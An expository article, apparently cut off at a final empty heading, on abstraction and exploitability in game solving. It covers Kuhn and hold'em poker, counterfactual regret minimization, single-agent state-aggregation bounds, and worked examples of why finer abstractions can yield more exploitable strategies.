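# Abstraction exploitability in multi-agent games

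## Games, abstraction and exploitability

In game theory, an *abstraction* is a smaller version of a game that gives players less precise information, fewer legal moves, or both. Many games are too large to solve directly, so researchers solve an abstraction and play the resulting strategy in the original, or *full*, game. The strategy may then lose heavily to an opponent who knows which details the abstraction lacks. *Exploitability*, the standard measure of this weakness, is the most that any opponent could win against the strategy beyond what perfect play would concede. Nearly all the research has used poker, where hidden cards and chance make analysis hard and chips provide an exact score. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 and set research groups' programs against one another, gave the field a common set of games.

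### A three-card game

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Harold Kuhn, 1950) reduces poker to a game that can be solved by hand. Two players each put one chip (the ante) into the pot and draw one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player I passes or bets one more chip. If player I passes, player II can also pass or bet one chip. If both pass, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other. A player who faces a bet either folds and loses the ante or calls with another chip, in which case the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. The six possible deals and five possible betting sequences give thirty possible plays.

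All thirty form a tree, with the deal at the root, the players' moves as branches and the payoffs at the tips. A game in this form is an *extensive-form game*, and Kuhn's is also *zero-sum*, since one player wins exactly what the other loses. Some positions look alike to the player who has to move. Player I, holding the 2, cannot tell whether player II has the 1 or the 3. Those two positions make up one *information set*, and player I must act the same way in both. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards at each of two points in the betting, so the game has twelve. A *strategy* gives a probability for every legal action at each of a player's information sets.

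Kuhn found that player II has only one optimal strategy. With the 3, player II always bets or calls. With the 2, player II passes if player I passes, and calls a bet one time in three. With the 1, player II never calls, but bluffs one time in three by betting after a pass. To see why the bluffing frequency is one third, suppose player I holds the 2, passes, and sees player II bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against the 3, so if player II bluffs with probability $\xi$ when holding the 1, calling earns $(2\xi-2)/(1+\xi)$ on average, which equals $-1$ exactly when $\xi = 1/3$. Player I could gain by always calling with the 2 if player II bluffed more often than this, or by always folding it if player II bluffed less often.

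Player I has a whole family of optimal strategies: bet the 3 at once with any probability $\gamma$, bluff with the 1 with probability $\gamma/3$, and call with the 2 with probability $\gamma/3 + 1/3$. Any of them, together with II's strategy, forms a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. On average I then loses 1/18 of a chip per game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, its *value*:

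$$v^* = \max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two players' strategies and $u_1$ is player 1's average winnings. The highest average winnings player 1 can guarantee are equal to the lowest amount player 2 can limit player 1 to.

### Best response and exploitability

A *best response* to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, defines the exploitability of player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ as the value of the game to $i$ minus what $i$ gets against a best response:

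$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i) = v_i - u_i(\sigma_i,\, b_{-i}(\sigma_i))$$

where $v_i$ is the value to player $i$ and $b_{-i}(\sigma_i)$ is the opponent's best response. An equilibrium strategy scores zero, and no strategy scores less.

If player II in Kuhn's game never bluffs, and bets or calls only with the 3, a player I who knows this can work out the best reply for each card. With the 1, player I should bet. Player II folds the 2 and calls with the 3, so player I wins 1 half the time and loses 2 half the time, an average of $-1/2$, whereas passing would always lose 1. With the 2, player I should pass and fold to any bet, which averages zero. With the 3, player I wins the ante whatever happens. Over the three cards, player I earns an average of 1/6 of a chip per game. Player II would win an average of 1/18 with optimal play but loses 1/6 here, so the exploitability of the never-bluffing strategy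 is $1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9$ of a chip.

But the same honest player II still collects the full 1/18 against any of player I's optimal strategies, so even years of play between them would not reveal the flaw in II's strategy. Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the strategy completely, including its probabilities, but not the cards or the outcome of the next random choice, and who computes the perfect reply. It is a worst-case measure, and a real opponent may learn less about the strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, call it the natural metric for any method that has to produce a strong strategy without knowing how the opponent will play.

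In poker the players usually swap seats after each game, and the value of a pair of games is then zero by symmetry. Johanson therefore averages a best responder's winnings over the two seats:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1)) + u_1(b_1(\sigma_2), \sigma_2)}{2}$$

This is convenient, because nobody needs to know the value of a large game in order to measure a strategy for it.

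### Finding an equilibrium

Kuhn could list the deterministic strategies, 27 for player I and 64 for player II, and work from a table of payoffs. This is impractical even for a game as small as Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). Later methods instead work on information sets one at a time.

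The most widely used of these is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). Two strategies play each other repeatedly. At each information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there than by following the current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that point. In the next iteration, the player picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if none is positive. The strategy in any one iteration may be poor, but the average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they once knew. After $T$ iterations,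 player $i$'s average regret is at most $\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from its average strategy, so running four times as many iterations halves the guaranteed error. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every update, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts its error in practice at roughly $1/T$.

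CFR needs memory in proportion to the number of information sets. For the card games that people actually play, this is the obstacle.

### The poker games and their sizes

Texas hold'em uses a full 52-card pack. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards then appear in three stages: three cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). A round of betting follows the private deal and each of the three stages. A player who folds gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones. Most research concerns the two-player, or heads-up, form. One player opens with a forced bet called the *big blind*, and the other with a *small blind* half that size.

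In the *limit* game, the rules fix each bet at one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two, and allow at most four bets per round. In the *no-limit* game, a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to everything they have left. Betting everything is called going "all-in".

Researchers state results in thousandths of a big blind per game, or *mbb/g*. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g on average, since they lose a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. According to Johanson's thesis, a strong professional aims to win 50 mbb/g, and a program that always raises has a calculated loss of about 3,698 mbb/g to a best response. Older papers use millibets per hand (mb/h), which are thousandths of a *small bet*, the fixed bet of the early rounds. The two units are equal in limit Texas hold'em.

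Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, computed the exact number of states and information sets in both games. Limit hold'em has $3.162 \times 10^{17}$ states (earlier papers gave $9.17 \times 10^{17}$, often rounded to $10^{18}$) and $3.194 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Nearly all of the information sets are in the last round, where one player can see any of 56 billion combinations of cards after any of 5,670 betting sequences. The no-limit game that the competition adopted in 2010, in which the blinds are \$50 and \$100 and each player has \$20,000, has $6.3 \times 10^{164}$ states and $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ information sets.

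Bet sizes account for most of that difference. In 2009 the competition used blinds of \$1 and \$2 and gave each player \$400. The cards were the same as in the 2010 game, and players also started with 200 big blinds, but the 2009 game had only about $1.4 \times 10^{51}$ states. Multiplying the dollar amounts by fifty let players bet in much finer steps, which raised the count by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Johanson estimates that a standard version of CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em and $10^{138}$ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes) for the 2010 no-limit game.

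In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced a solution of limit hold'em that used CFR+, heavy data compression and 900 core-years of computing. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb/g, just below their threshold of 1 mbb/g. They chose that threshold because someone who played a perfect counter-strategy for twelve hours a day over seventy years could not reliably tell a smaller flaw from luck. A comparable solution is not possible for a game with $10^{161}$ information sets.

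Researchers often use Leduc hold'em for experiments that need exact answers. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) introduced it as a small game that keeps some of the strategy of the large one. The pack has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, one public card appears and a second round follows. A player whose card pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. The limit version fixes bets at two chips in the first round and four in the second, and allows two bets or raises per round. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and Waugh and colleagues gave each player twelve. Their Leduc results are in mb/h, where a small bet is two chips in the limit game and one chip in the no-limit game.

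### What an abstraction is

Some simplifications of a game lose no strategic information. In hold'em, a player can have 1,326 different pairs of cards before any public card appears, but these reduce to 169 kinds of hand because suits matter at that point only in whether they match. Merging equivalent hands throughout limit hold'em reduces the game to $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets. Any further reduction has to treat strategically different situations as the same.

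Waugh and colleagues define an abstraction for player $i$ as a pair $\alpha_i = \langle \alpha_i^{I}, \alpha_i^{A} \rangle$. Here $\alpha_i^{I}$ is a partition of the positions where $i$ moves that may merge the game's information sets but never splits them. At each position $h$, $\alpha_i^{A}$ gives a subset $\alpha_i^{A}(h) \subseteq A(h)$ of the legal actions, which must be the same at all positions in the same set of the partition. The *abstract game* is the original game with these partitions and action sets substituted for every player. An *information abstraction* coarsens the partition, and an *action abstraction* reduces the available actions. One abstraction *refines* another if it keeps all of the other's distinctions between positions and all of its actions, and possibly adds more. Refining an abstraction does not always make the resulting strategy less exploitable.

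Suppose player II in Kuhn's game merges the 1 and the 2 into a single *bucket*, "not a 3". Player II can still play the honest strategy but not the optimal one, which bluffs with the 1 and not with the 2. An action abstraction of no-limit hold'em might allow only a fold, a call, a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, although the rules allow thousands of bet sizes. Some abstractions also discard information a player learned earlier to make room for finer detail about the present. The abstract game then has *imperfect recall*, and CFR's usual guarantee no longer applies.

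*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes all of this as restricting the players' strategy spaces. The abstract game normally restricts the opponent as well, but the opponent in the full game can use strategies outside those restrictions.

### Abstract, solve, translate

The standard procedure has three steps, which Zinkevich and colleagues applied to the full game of limit hold'em. First, they built the abstract game. They ranked hands by a measure of their chances of winning and divided them into ten buckets of equal size, then divided each bucket into ten again after every new public card, without changing the betting. This reduced about $10^{14}$ information sets to 57 million. Next, they ran CFR on the abstract game for two billion iterations, which took just under two weeks on four processors. Finally, during play, the program looks up the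 bucket of its actual cards and draws an action from the probabilities stored for that bucket.

The third step is harder with an action abstraction because the opponent may make an *off-tree action*, a legal move that the abstract game leaves out, and the stored strategy has no reply to it. The program then needs a rule for replacing that move with one in the abstract game, which is called *action translation* (Sandholm also calls it reverse mapping). For instance, if an opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, a program might respond as if the bet were four chips, the size of the pot.

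At first, people who knew poker chose the abstractions. Automated methods for poker date from 2006, but *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) still describes general-purpose methods as difficult to find. There is less disagreement about how to judge an abstraction. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) plots exploitability against the size of the abstract game, where lower is better for both. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) computes an exact best response to the strategy in the full game, with every distinction between hands restored.

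A strategy's measured exploitability depends on whether the best response is restricted to the same abstraction. The strategy of Zinkevich and colleagues could lose no more than 2.2 mb/h to an opponent confined to the same buckets. They pointed out that this bound did not cover opponents outside the abstraction, and until 2011 no one could calculate how much such an opponent would win at limit hold'em.

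## Why a simplification that is safe for one agent fails against an opponent

Merging situations is also common in planning problems with a single decision-maker, such as steering a robot or routing a taxi. In those problems, designers can calculate in advance an upper bound on how much merging worsens the plan. The bound assumes that nothing in the environment reacts to the merging, but an opponent can react to it.

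### Merging states for a single agent

The standard model of such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The *optimal action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

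*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid ten rows high and four columns wide. The agent can move left, right or up, and earns rewards only at the top. The column doesn't affect how soon it can get there, so all four squares in a row have the same optimal action values. Merging each row into one state reduces forty states to ten, and the agent can still act optimally.

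Exact ties like these are rare, so Abel and colleagues also allow a merger of two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ if their action values are close:

$$|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The merged states form a smaller MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the original states. The agent finds the best policy for the small MDP and follows it in the original one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its loss from any starting state is at most

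$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof begins with the error from averaging over states whose values lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another. This error is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and with discounting it adds up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The small MDP may therefore overestimate one action's value by that much and underestimate another's by the same amount, so the action that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

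With $\varepsilon = 0$ the loss is zero, but the bound weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. Abel and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ in their experiments, which makes the bound $800\varepsilon$. No policy can earn more than 20 in total at that discount, so the bound rules out no possible loss once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025. Actual losses were often much smaller than the bound allows, but in a taxi problem the policy kept its full value up to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.025 and then deteriorated sharply. Abel and colleagues attributed the drop to the merger having erased information the taxi needed to finish its job.

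Comparing optimal action values is only one possible test. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified the options by what the merged states must have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five possibilities:

- the same rewards and transition probabilities;
- the same action values under every policy;
- the same optimal action values;
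- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action only.

Planning in the merged model gives an optimal policy under any of the first four rules, but can fail to do so under the last. In a grid world that Walsh and colleagues built, the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to determine the best action, yet a planner given only this coordinate found a suboptimal policy. A planner given both coordinates found an optimal one.

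### Does a finer abstraction always help a single agent?

A refinement lets the agent do everything it could do before, and possibly more. If $\Pi_\beta$ is the set of policies that a coarse abstraction allows, $\Pi_\alpha$ the set that a refinement of it allows, and $J(\pi)$ the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the original problem, then

$$\Pi_\beta \subseteq \Pi_\alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha} J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\beta} J(\pi)$$

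This concerns the best policy in each set. A planner that works from averaged rewards may not find it.

Suppose an agent can invest or spend. In state 1, investing earns no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, investing earns a reward of 1 and the agent stays there. Spending earns 0.6 in either state and leaves the state unchanged. With discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, always investing earns a discounted total of 9 from state 1 or 10 from state 2, while always spending earns 6 from either. Investing is best in both states, so the agent can still follow the best policy after they are merged. But if the merged model gives the states equal weight, investing appears to earn 0.5 per step and spending 0.6, so the planner chooses to spend.

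Better weights would help here, because an agent that invests is in state 2 nearly all the time. In *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, Van Roy (2006) finds benefits in weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run.

A refinement can even make the computed policy worse. Suppose we add a state 3, in which investing yields 1, spending yields 0 and the state never changes. If we merge all three states with equal weights, investing appears to yield 2/3 and spending 0.4, so the planner invests in every state, which is optimal. Separating state 3 from the other two refines the abstraction but brings back the mistake in states 1 and 2.

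In games, a finer abstraction can also lead to a more exploitable strategy. Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, write that such pathologies "cannot exist in single-agent settings". This holds if merging only restricts the agent's strategy and the solver still scores each permitted strategy with the true payoffs and probabilities. The investment example doesn't meet that condition because averaging changed the payoffs. With an opponent, merging can do damage even when every payoff is exact.

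### A two-state game

In a game invented for illustration, a defender and an attacker both see a state, which is L or R with probability 1/2 each. They then pick left or right at the same time. The defender earns something only if the choices match, and the attacker loses the same amount.

| State | Both pick left | Both pick right | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0 |

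At equilibrium, the attacker and the defender each pick left with probability 1/3 in state L and 2/3 in state R. In state L, the defender earns $2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$ on average by picking left and $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ by picking right. The same holds in state R with the directions reversed, so the value of the game is 2/3.

Suppose the attacker always plays this strategy. The defender then faces a single-agent problem in which both actions are worth exactly 2/3 in both states, so the states pass Abel and colleagues' test with $\varepsilon = 0$. A defender who merges the states must pick left with the same probability $p$ in each, but still earns 2/3 for any $p$.

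An attacker who knows about the merger can switch to picking right in L and left in R. The choices then match with probability $1-p$ in L and $p$ in R, and each match pays only 1, so the defender earns

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac12$$

The $p$ cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's probabilities, only that they are the same in both states. A merged defender can therefore guarantee at most 1/2, and its exploitability is at least $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$. Knowing $p$ would help the attacker further only if $p$ were below 1/3 or above 2/3. For example, a defender who always picks left earns nothing against an attacker who always picks right.

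A solver that applies the merger to both players would not reveal this. If neither player sees the state, a match on either side is worth 1.5 on average, so both players choose each side with equal probability and the solver reports a value of 3/4. That is more than the 2/3 the defender could earn with full information, because the merger also hides the state from the attacker. If only the attacker could not see the state, the value would be 1. Against an attacker who sees the state, the defender's even mixture guarantees only 1/2.

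Designers usually apply the same abstraction to both players. In *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) call this a default assumption and a matter of convenience, since a single run of the solver then produces strategies for every player. A lone agent typically uses the finest abstraction its computer can handle. Bard and colleagues point out that when there are opponents, the designer must also choose an abstraction for them, which means guessing what they know and can compute.

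### Why the single-agent test misses the danger

Abel and colleagues' theorem still holds in the two-state game for any fixed attacker. But when the attacker switches, the action values change. In L, left is worth 0 to the defender and right is worth 1; in R, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. The largest difference in action values between the two states rises from 0 to 1, so they no longer pass the test that justified merging them.

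The two ways of measuring the cost can be set side by side. Let $\Sigma_1$ be the set of all the defender's strategies, $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ the set that the merger allows, $\Sigma_2$ the set of all the attacker's strategies, and $\sigma_2^*$ the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The single-agent test measures

$$\max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)-\max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)=\tfrac23-\tfrac23=0$$

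whereas the cost to a defender who needs a guarantee is the value of the game, $v^*$, minus the most that a merged defender can guarantee:

$$v^*-\max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

In the second expression, the attacker picks a new strategy after the merger has narrowed the defender's options. Single-agent theory omits this step by design. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) proves results for a very wide class of environments, but it mostly treats the environment as fixed, and it lists chess among the problems that are already Markov, but only "with static opponent".

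Action values at equilibrium are a particularly poor guide because an equilibrium opponent often makes a player indifferent between actions. The defender gains nothing against the equilibrium attacker by picking left a third of the time in L and two thirds of the time in R, but those probabilities remove any incentive for the attacker to switch. A lone agent in a fixed environment doesn't need such probabilities because some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is why Hutter considers only deterministic policies. When a lone agent does benefit from randomizing, the abstraction itself may be the cause. In a navigation example from *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026), a finer aggregation removes the need to randomize and gets the agent to its goal faster.

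The attacker in the two-state game can tell apart the states that the defender has merged. A poker player's cards are hidden from the opponent, but merging them can still do harm, as merging the 1 and the 2 in Kuhn's game shows. The honest strategy remains available to player II after that merger and earns the full 1/18 of a chip against any optimal player I, so the merger does no harm by the single-agent measure. But player I can exploit the honest strategy. The best guarantee open to a merged player II is an average of exactly zero, achieved by bluffing one time in three and calling one time in three with either low card. The merger therefore lowers player II's guarantee by the entire 1/18.

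Removing actions can be just as misleading. Sandholm and Singh, in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, describe a defender who can guard location A, guard location B or stand between them. The defender gets 2 for guarding the location the attacker chooses, 0 for guarding the other and 1 for standing between them. In an abstraction where the attacker can only choose A, the defender guards A and expects 2. In the full game the attacker goes to B and the defender gets 0, although standing between them would have guaranteed 1. Sandholm and Singh attribute the problem to opponents who "may not honor the abstraction when playing".

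A stricter test that compares states under every combination of the two players' actions would have kept L and R separate, because matching on left has a payoff of 2 in one state and 1 in the other. Sandholm and Singh's bounds for games start from comparisons of this sort.

Values computed under one pair of strategies can still be useful for building abstractions. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* runs a few iterations of CFR on the full game, records what each hand is worth, and puts hands with similar values in the same bucket. One experiment used the last betting round of a form of hold'em with two separate sets of public cards, and divided the hands into 200 buckets. Compared with grouping hands by their chance of winning against a random hand, grouping them by their value at the start of the round gave a strategy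 about 60% more exploitable, while grouping them by their values at every decision in the round gave one 84% less exploitable. A single value can't distinguish hands that are worth the same at the start but call for different play later. Even the fuller set of values comes from one pair of strategies, so the method is supported by measured exploitability rather than by a theorem like the one for a single agent.

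## How a finer abstraction can produce a weaker strategy

Adding information or actions to an abstract game can make the resulting strategy more exploitable. Waugh and colleagues found this in 2009 by testing games small enough to solve exactly. Their result showed that a larger abstract game, though closer to real poker, does not in general yield a strategy closer to perfect play. Researchers had assumed it did because, in the early years of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, the team that had solved the largest abstract game usually won.

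### Monotonicity

As with a single agent, refining the abstraction leaves every earlier strategy available. The resulting strategy can still be weaker because the solver computes a pair of strategies in equilibrium with each other, rather than picking the best available strategy. The strategy it computes for one player therefore also depends on what the abstraction allows the other player to do.

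Waugh and colleagues call the assumption *monotonicity* and distinguish two forms of it. Under strong monotonicity, every equilibrium strategy of the finer game is at most as exploitable as every equilibrium strategy of the coarser one:

$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\beta}) \quad \text{for all equilibria } \sigma^{\alpha}, \sigma^{\beta}$$

Weak monotonicity compares only the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of each game:

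$$\min_{\sigma^{\alpha}} \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\alpha}) \le \min_{\sigma^{\beta}} \varepsilon_i(\sigma_i^{\beta})$$

Both forms have narrower versions. *Player monotonicity* covers only refinements of the player's own abstraction, and *opponent monotonicity* only those of the opponent's. Waugh and colleagues found counterexamples to every version. Most solvers return whichever equilibrium they reach, so a team that solves the largest game it can is assuming that the strong form holds.

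### When refinement is safe

They also proved that refining a player's own abstraction never raises exploitability if the opponent has no abstraction at all. Suppose player 1 uses either $\alpha$ or the coarser $\beta$, while player 2 has every strategy of the full game. With $v^*$ as the value of the full game to player 1,

$$
\begin{aligned}
v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) &= \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}, \sigma_2) \\
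&= \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\alpha}} \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \\
&\ge \max_{\sigma_1 \in \Sigma_1^{\beta}} \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \\
&= v^* - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta})
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of exploitability. The second follows from the minimax theorem, because an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game with perfect recall has the best worst-case value of any strategy in its set. The third holds because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The fourth repeats the first two steps for $\beta$. Cancelling $v^*$ gives $\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\alpha}) \le \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1^{\beta})$.

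If player 2 also has an abstraction, the second line fails. The solver then maximizes player 1's worst case over the smaller set $\Sigma_2^{\alpha}$, and for any strategy $\sigma_1$

$$\min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2^{\alpha}} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ge \min_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

The solver therefore ranks strategies by a number that may be too high, and the error varies from one strategy to another. A refinement can give player 1 a new strategy with an error so large that the solver ranks it first.

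It follows from the theorem that a strategy solved against an unabstracted opponent is the least exploitable strategy the player's abstraction can represent, as Fujii (2023) also points out in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*. The abstraction makes that much exploitability unavoidable, and any more comes from solving against a restricted opponent.

Fujii uses the theorem to measure the value of each kind of information in Goofspiel, a game in which two players bid numbered cards for prize cards. The first player sees everything, and the second sees some subset of four features: the prize on offer, the prizes still in the deck, the opponent's remaining cards and the difference in score. In the five-card game, extra features raised the second player's expected return. Averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added, the prize on offer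 and the prizes still in the deck each raised that return about three times as much as either of the other two features.

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theorem to poker hands but states it with a strict inequality, which would make a finer grouping always better. The original proof shows only that a finer grouping is no worse. A refinement can perform equally well, for example, if the added distinction doesn't matter to the play, or if nothing is added, since every abstraction counts as a refinement of itself.

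The theorem is of little direct use in large poker games, because a solver that leaves one player unabstracted must store that player's full strategy. Waugh et al. and Fu et al. both describe this as infeasible at full scale.

### A game with two rows and four columns

Waugh and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game in which two players choose at the same time. The row player picks A or B, the column player picks a, b, c or d, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

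| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player picks B with probability $q$, their expected payoffs against the four columns are $7$, $2+8q$, $8-3q$ and $6q$. The row player is guaranteed only the lowest of these. That minimum is highest when columns c and d give the same expected payoff, at $q = 8/9$, so the value of the game is $16/3$, or about 5.33.

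Now suppose an abstraction leaves the column player only a and b. When $q$ is at least $5/8$, column b gives the row player at least 7, so the column player can do no better than a. Every $q$ from $5/8$ to 1 therefore guarantees the row player 7 and is an equilibrium strategy in the abstract game. In the full game, $q = 8/9$ is the equilibrium strategy and is not exploitable, but at $q = 5/8$ an opponent who chooses d reduces the row player's payoff to 3.75, so the exploitability is 1.58.

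Giving the column player c as well refines the abstraction. The row player's only equilibrium strategy is now at the point where b and c pay the same:

$$2 + 8q = 8 - 3q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{6}{11}$$

Against this strategy, column d yields $36/11$, or about 3.27, so the strategy's exploitability is 2.06. This is higher than the exploitability of any equilibrium strategy of the coarser game.

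| Columns allowed | Row player's $q$ | Value of the abstract game | Guarantee in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 | 0 to 1.58 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 | 2.06 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |

Adding column c gives the row player a reason to play A more often, because A yields 8 against c and B yields only 5. The best reply to A is d, which holds it to 0, but d is still missing from the abstract game. The solver therefore shifts toward A until b makes any further shift harmful. Meanwhile, the value of the abstract game falls from 7 to 6.36, closer to the true 5.33, so a designer who watched only that number would think the abstraction had improved.

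Adding d instead of c gives a much less exploitable strategy. That strategy is still worse than the best equilibrium strategy of the game with only a and b, so weak monotonicity fails whether we add c or d.

Refining the row player's own abstraction can weaken its strategy even more. If the row player has only B and the column player only c, the row player earns 5. That is also the least B can earn in the full game, so its exploitability is just 1/3. If the row player can also choose A, it earns 8 against c, the column player's only option in the abstraction. The solver therefore recommends A every time and reports a value of 8. In the full game, the opponent can reply with d, which leaves the row player with 0 and makes the exploitability 5.33. If the column player had all four columns in the abstraction, adding A would raise the row player's guarantee from 5 to 5.33, in line with the theorem.

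### Leduc hold'em with merged cards

Waugh and colleagues then looked for the same effects in Leduc hold'em, using the kinds of abstraction that competition teams used for Texas hold'em. They solved each abstract game with a linear-programming package and computed the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, with an error of about $10^{-5}$ mb/h.

The abstractions for the limit game merge cards. One treats the jack and the queen as the same private card, and a refinement of it keeps all three ranks separate. In both, all a player learns about the public card is whether it pairs their own. The table gives the first player's exploitability in mb/h for each combination of abstractions.

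| First player | Opponent merges jack and queen | Opponent separates all three | Opponent has full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges jack and queen | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| Separates all three | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Has full information | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0.0 |

The last column falls from top to bottom, as it must under the theorem, but the other two do not. Separating the jack and the queen for both players, as a team with a larger computer would do, raises exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Separating them only for the first player raises it to 401.3, while separating them only for the opponent barely changes it.

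The last column also shows how much of the exploitability is unavoidable. A player who merges the jack and queen is exploitable by at least 69.0, so the remaining 203.2 of the 272.2 comes from solving against a restricted opponent. Separating the cards lowers the unavoidable part by 13.8 but raises the rest by 101.5.

The 491.0 result is the clearest case, because the first player is unrestricted and could play a strategy with zero exploitability. *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009) gives the exploitability of folding every hand as 500 mb/h, averaged over the two seats. A full-information strategy solved against an opponent with slightly coarse information is therefore about as exploitable as folding every hand.

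A player holding a queen when the public card is a king beats two of the four cards the other player might hold and loses to one. When the public card is a jack, the queen beats none and loses to three. An opponent who knows only that their queen is unpaired must play both situations the same way. A first player who can tell the two situations apart does well against that opponent by playing them differently, but a real opponent can also see the public card.

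Some refinements did help. Exploitability fell from 755.8 with all three ranks merged for both players to 440.6 with only the queen and king merged, and to 359.9 with the ranks kept separate. But it is not possible to tell in advance from the abstractions alone which refinements will help.

### Leduc hold'em with fewer bet sizes

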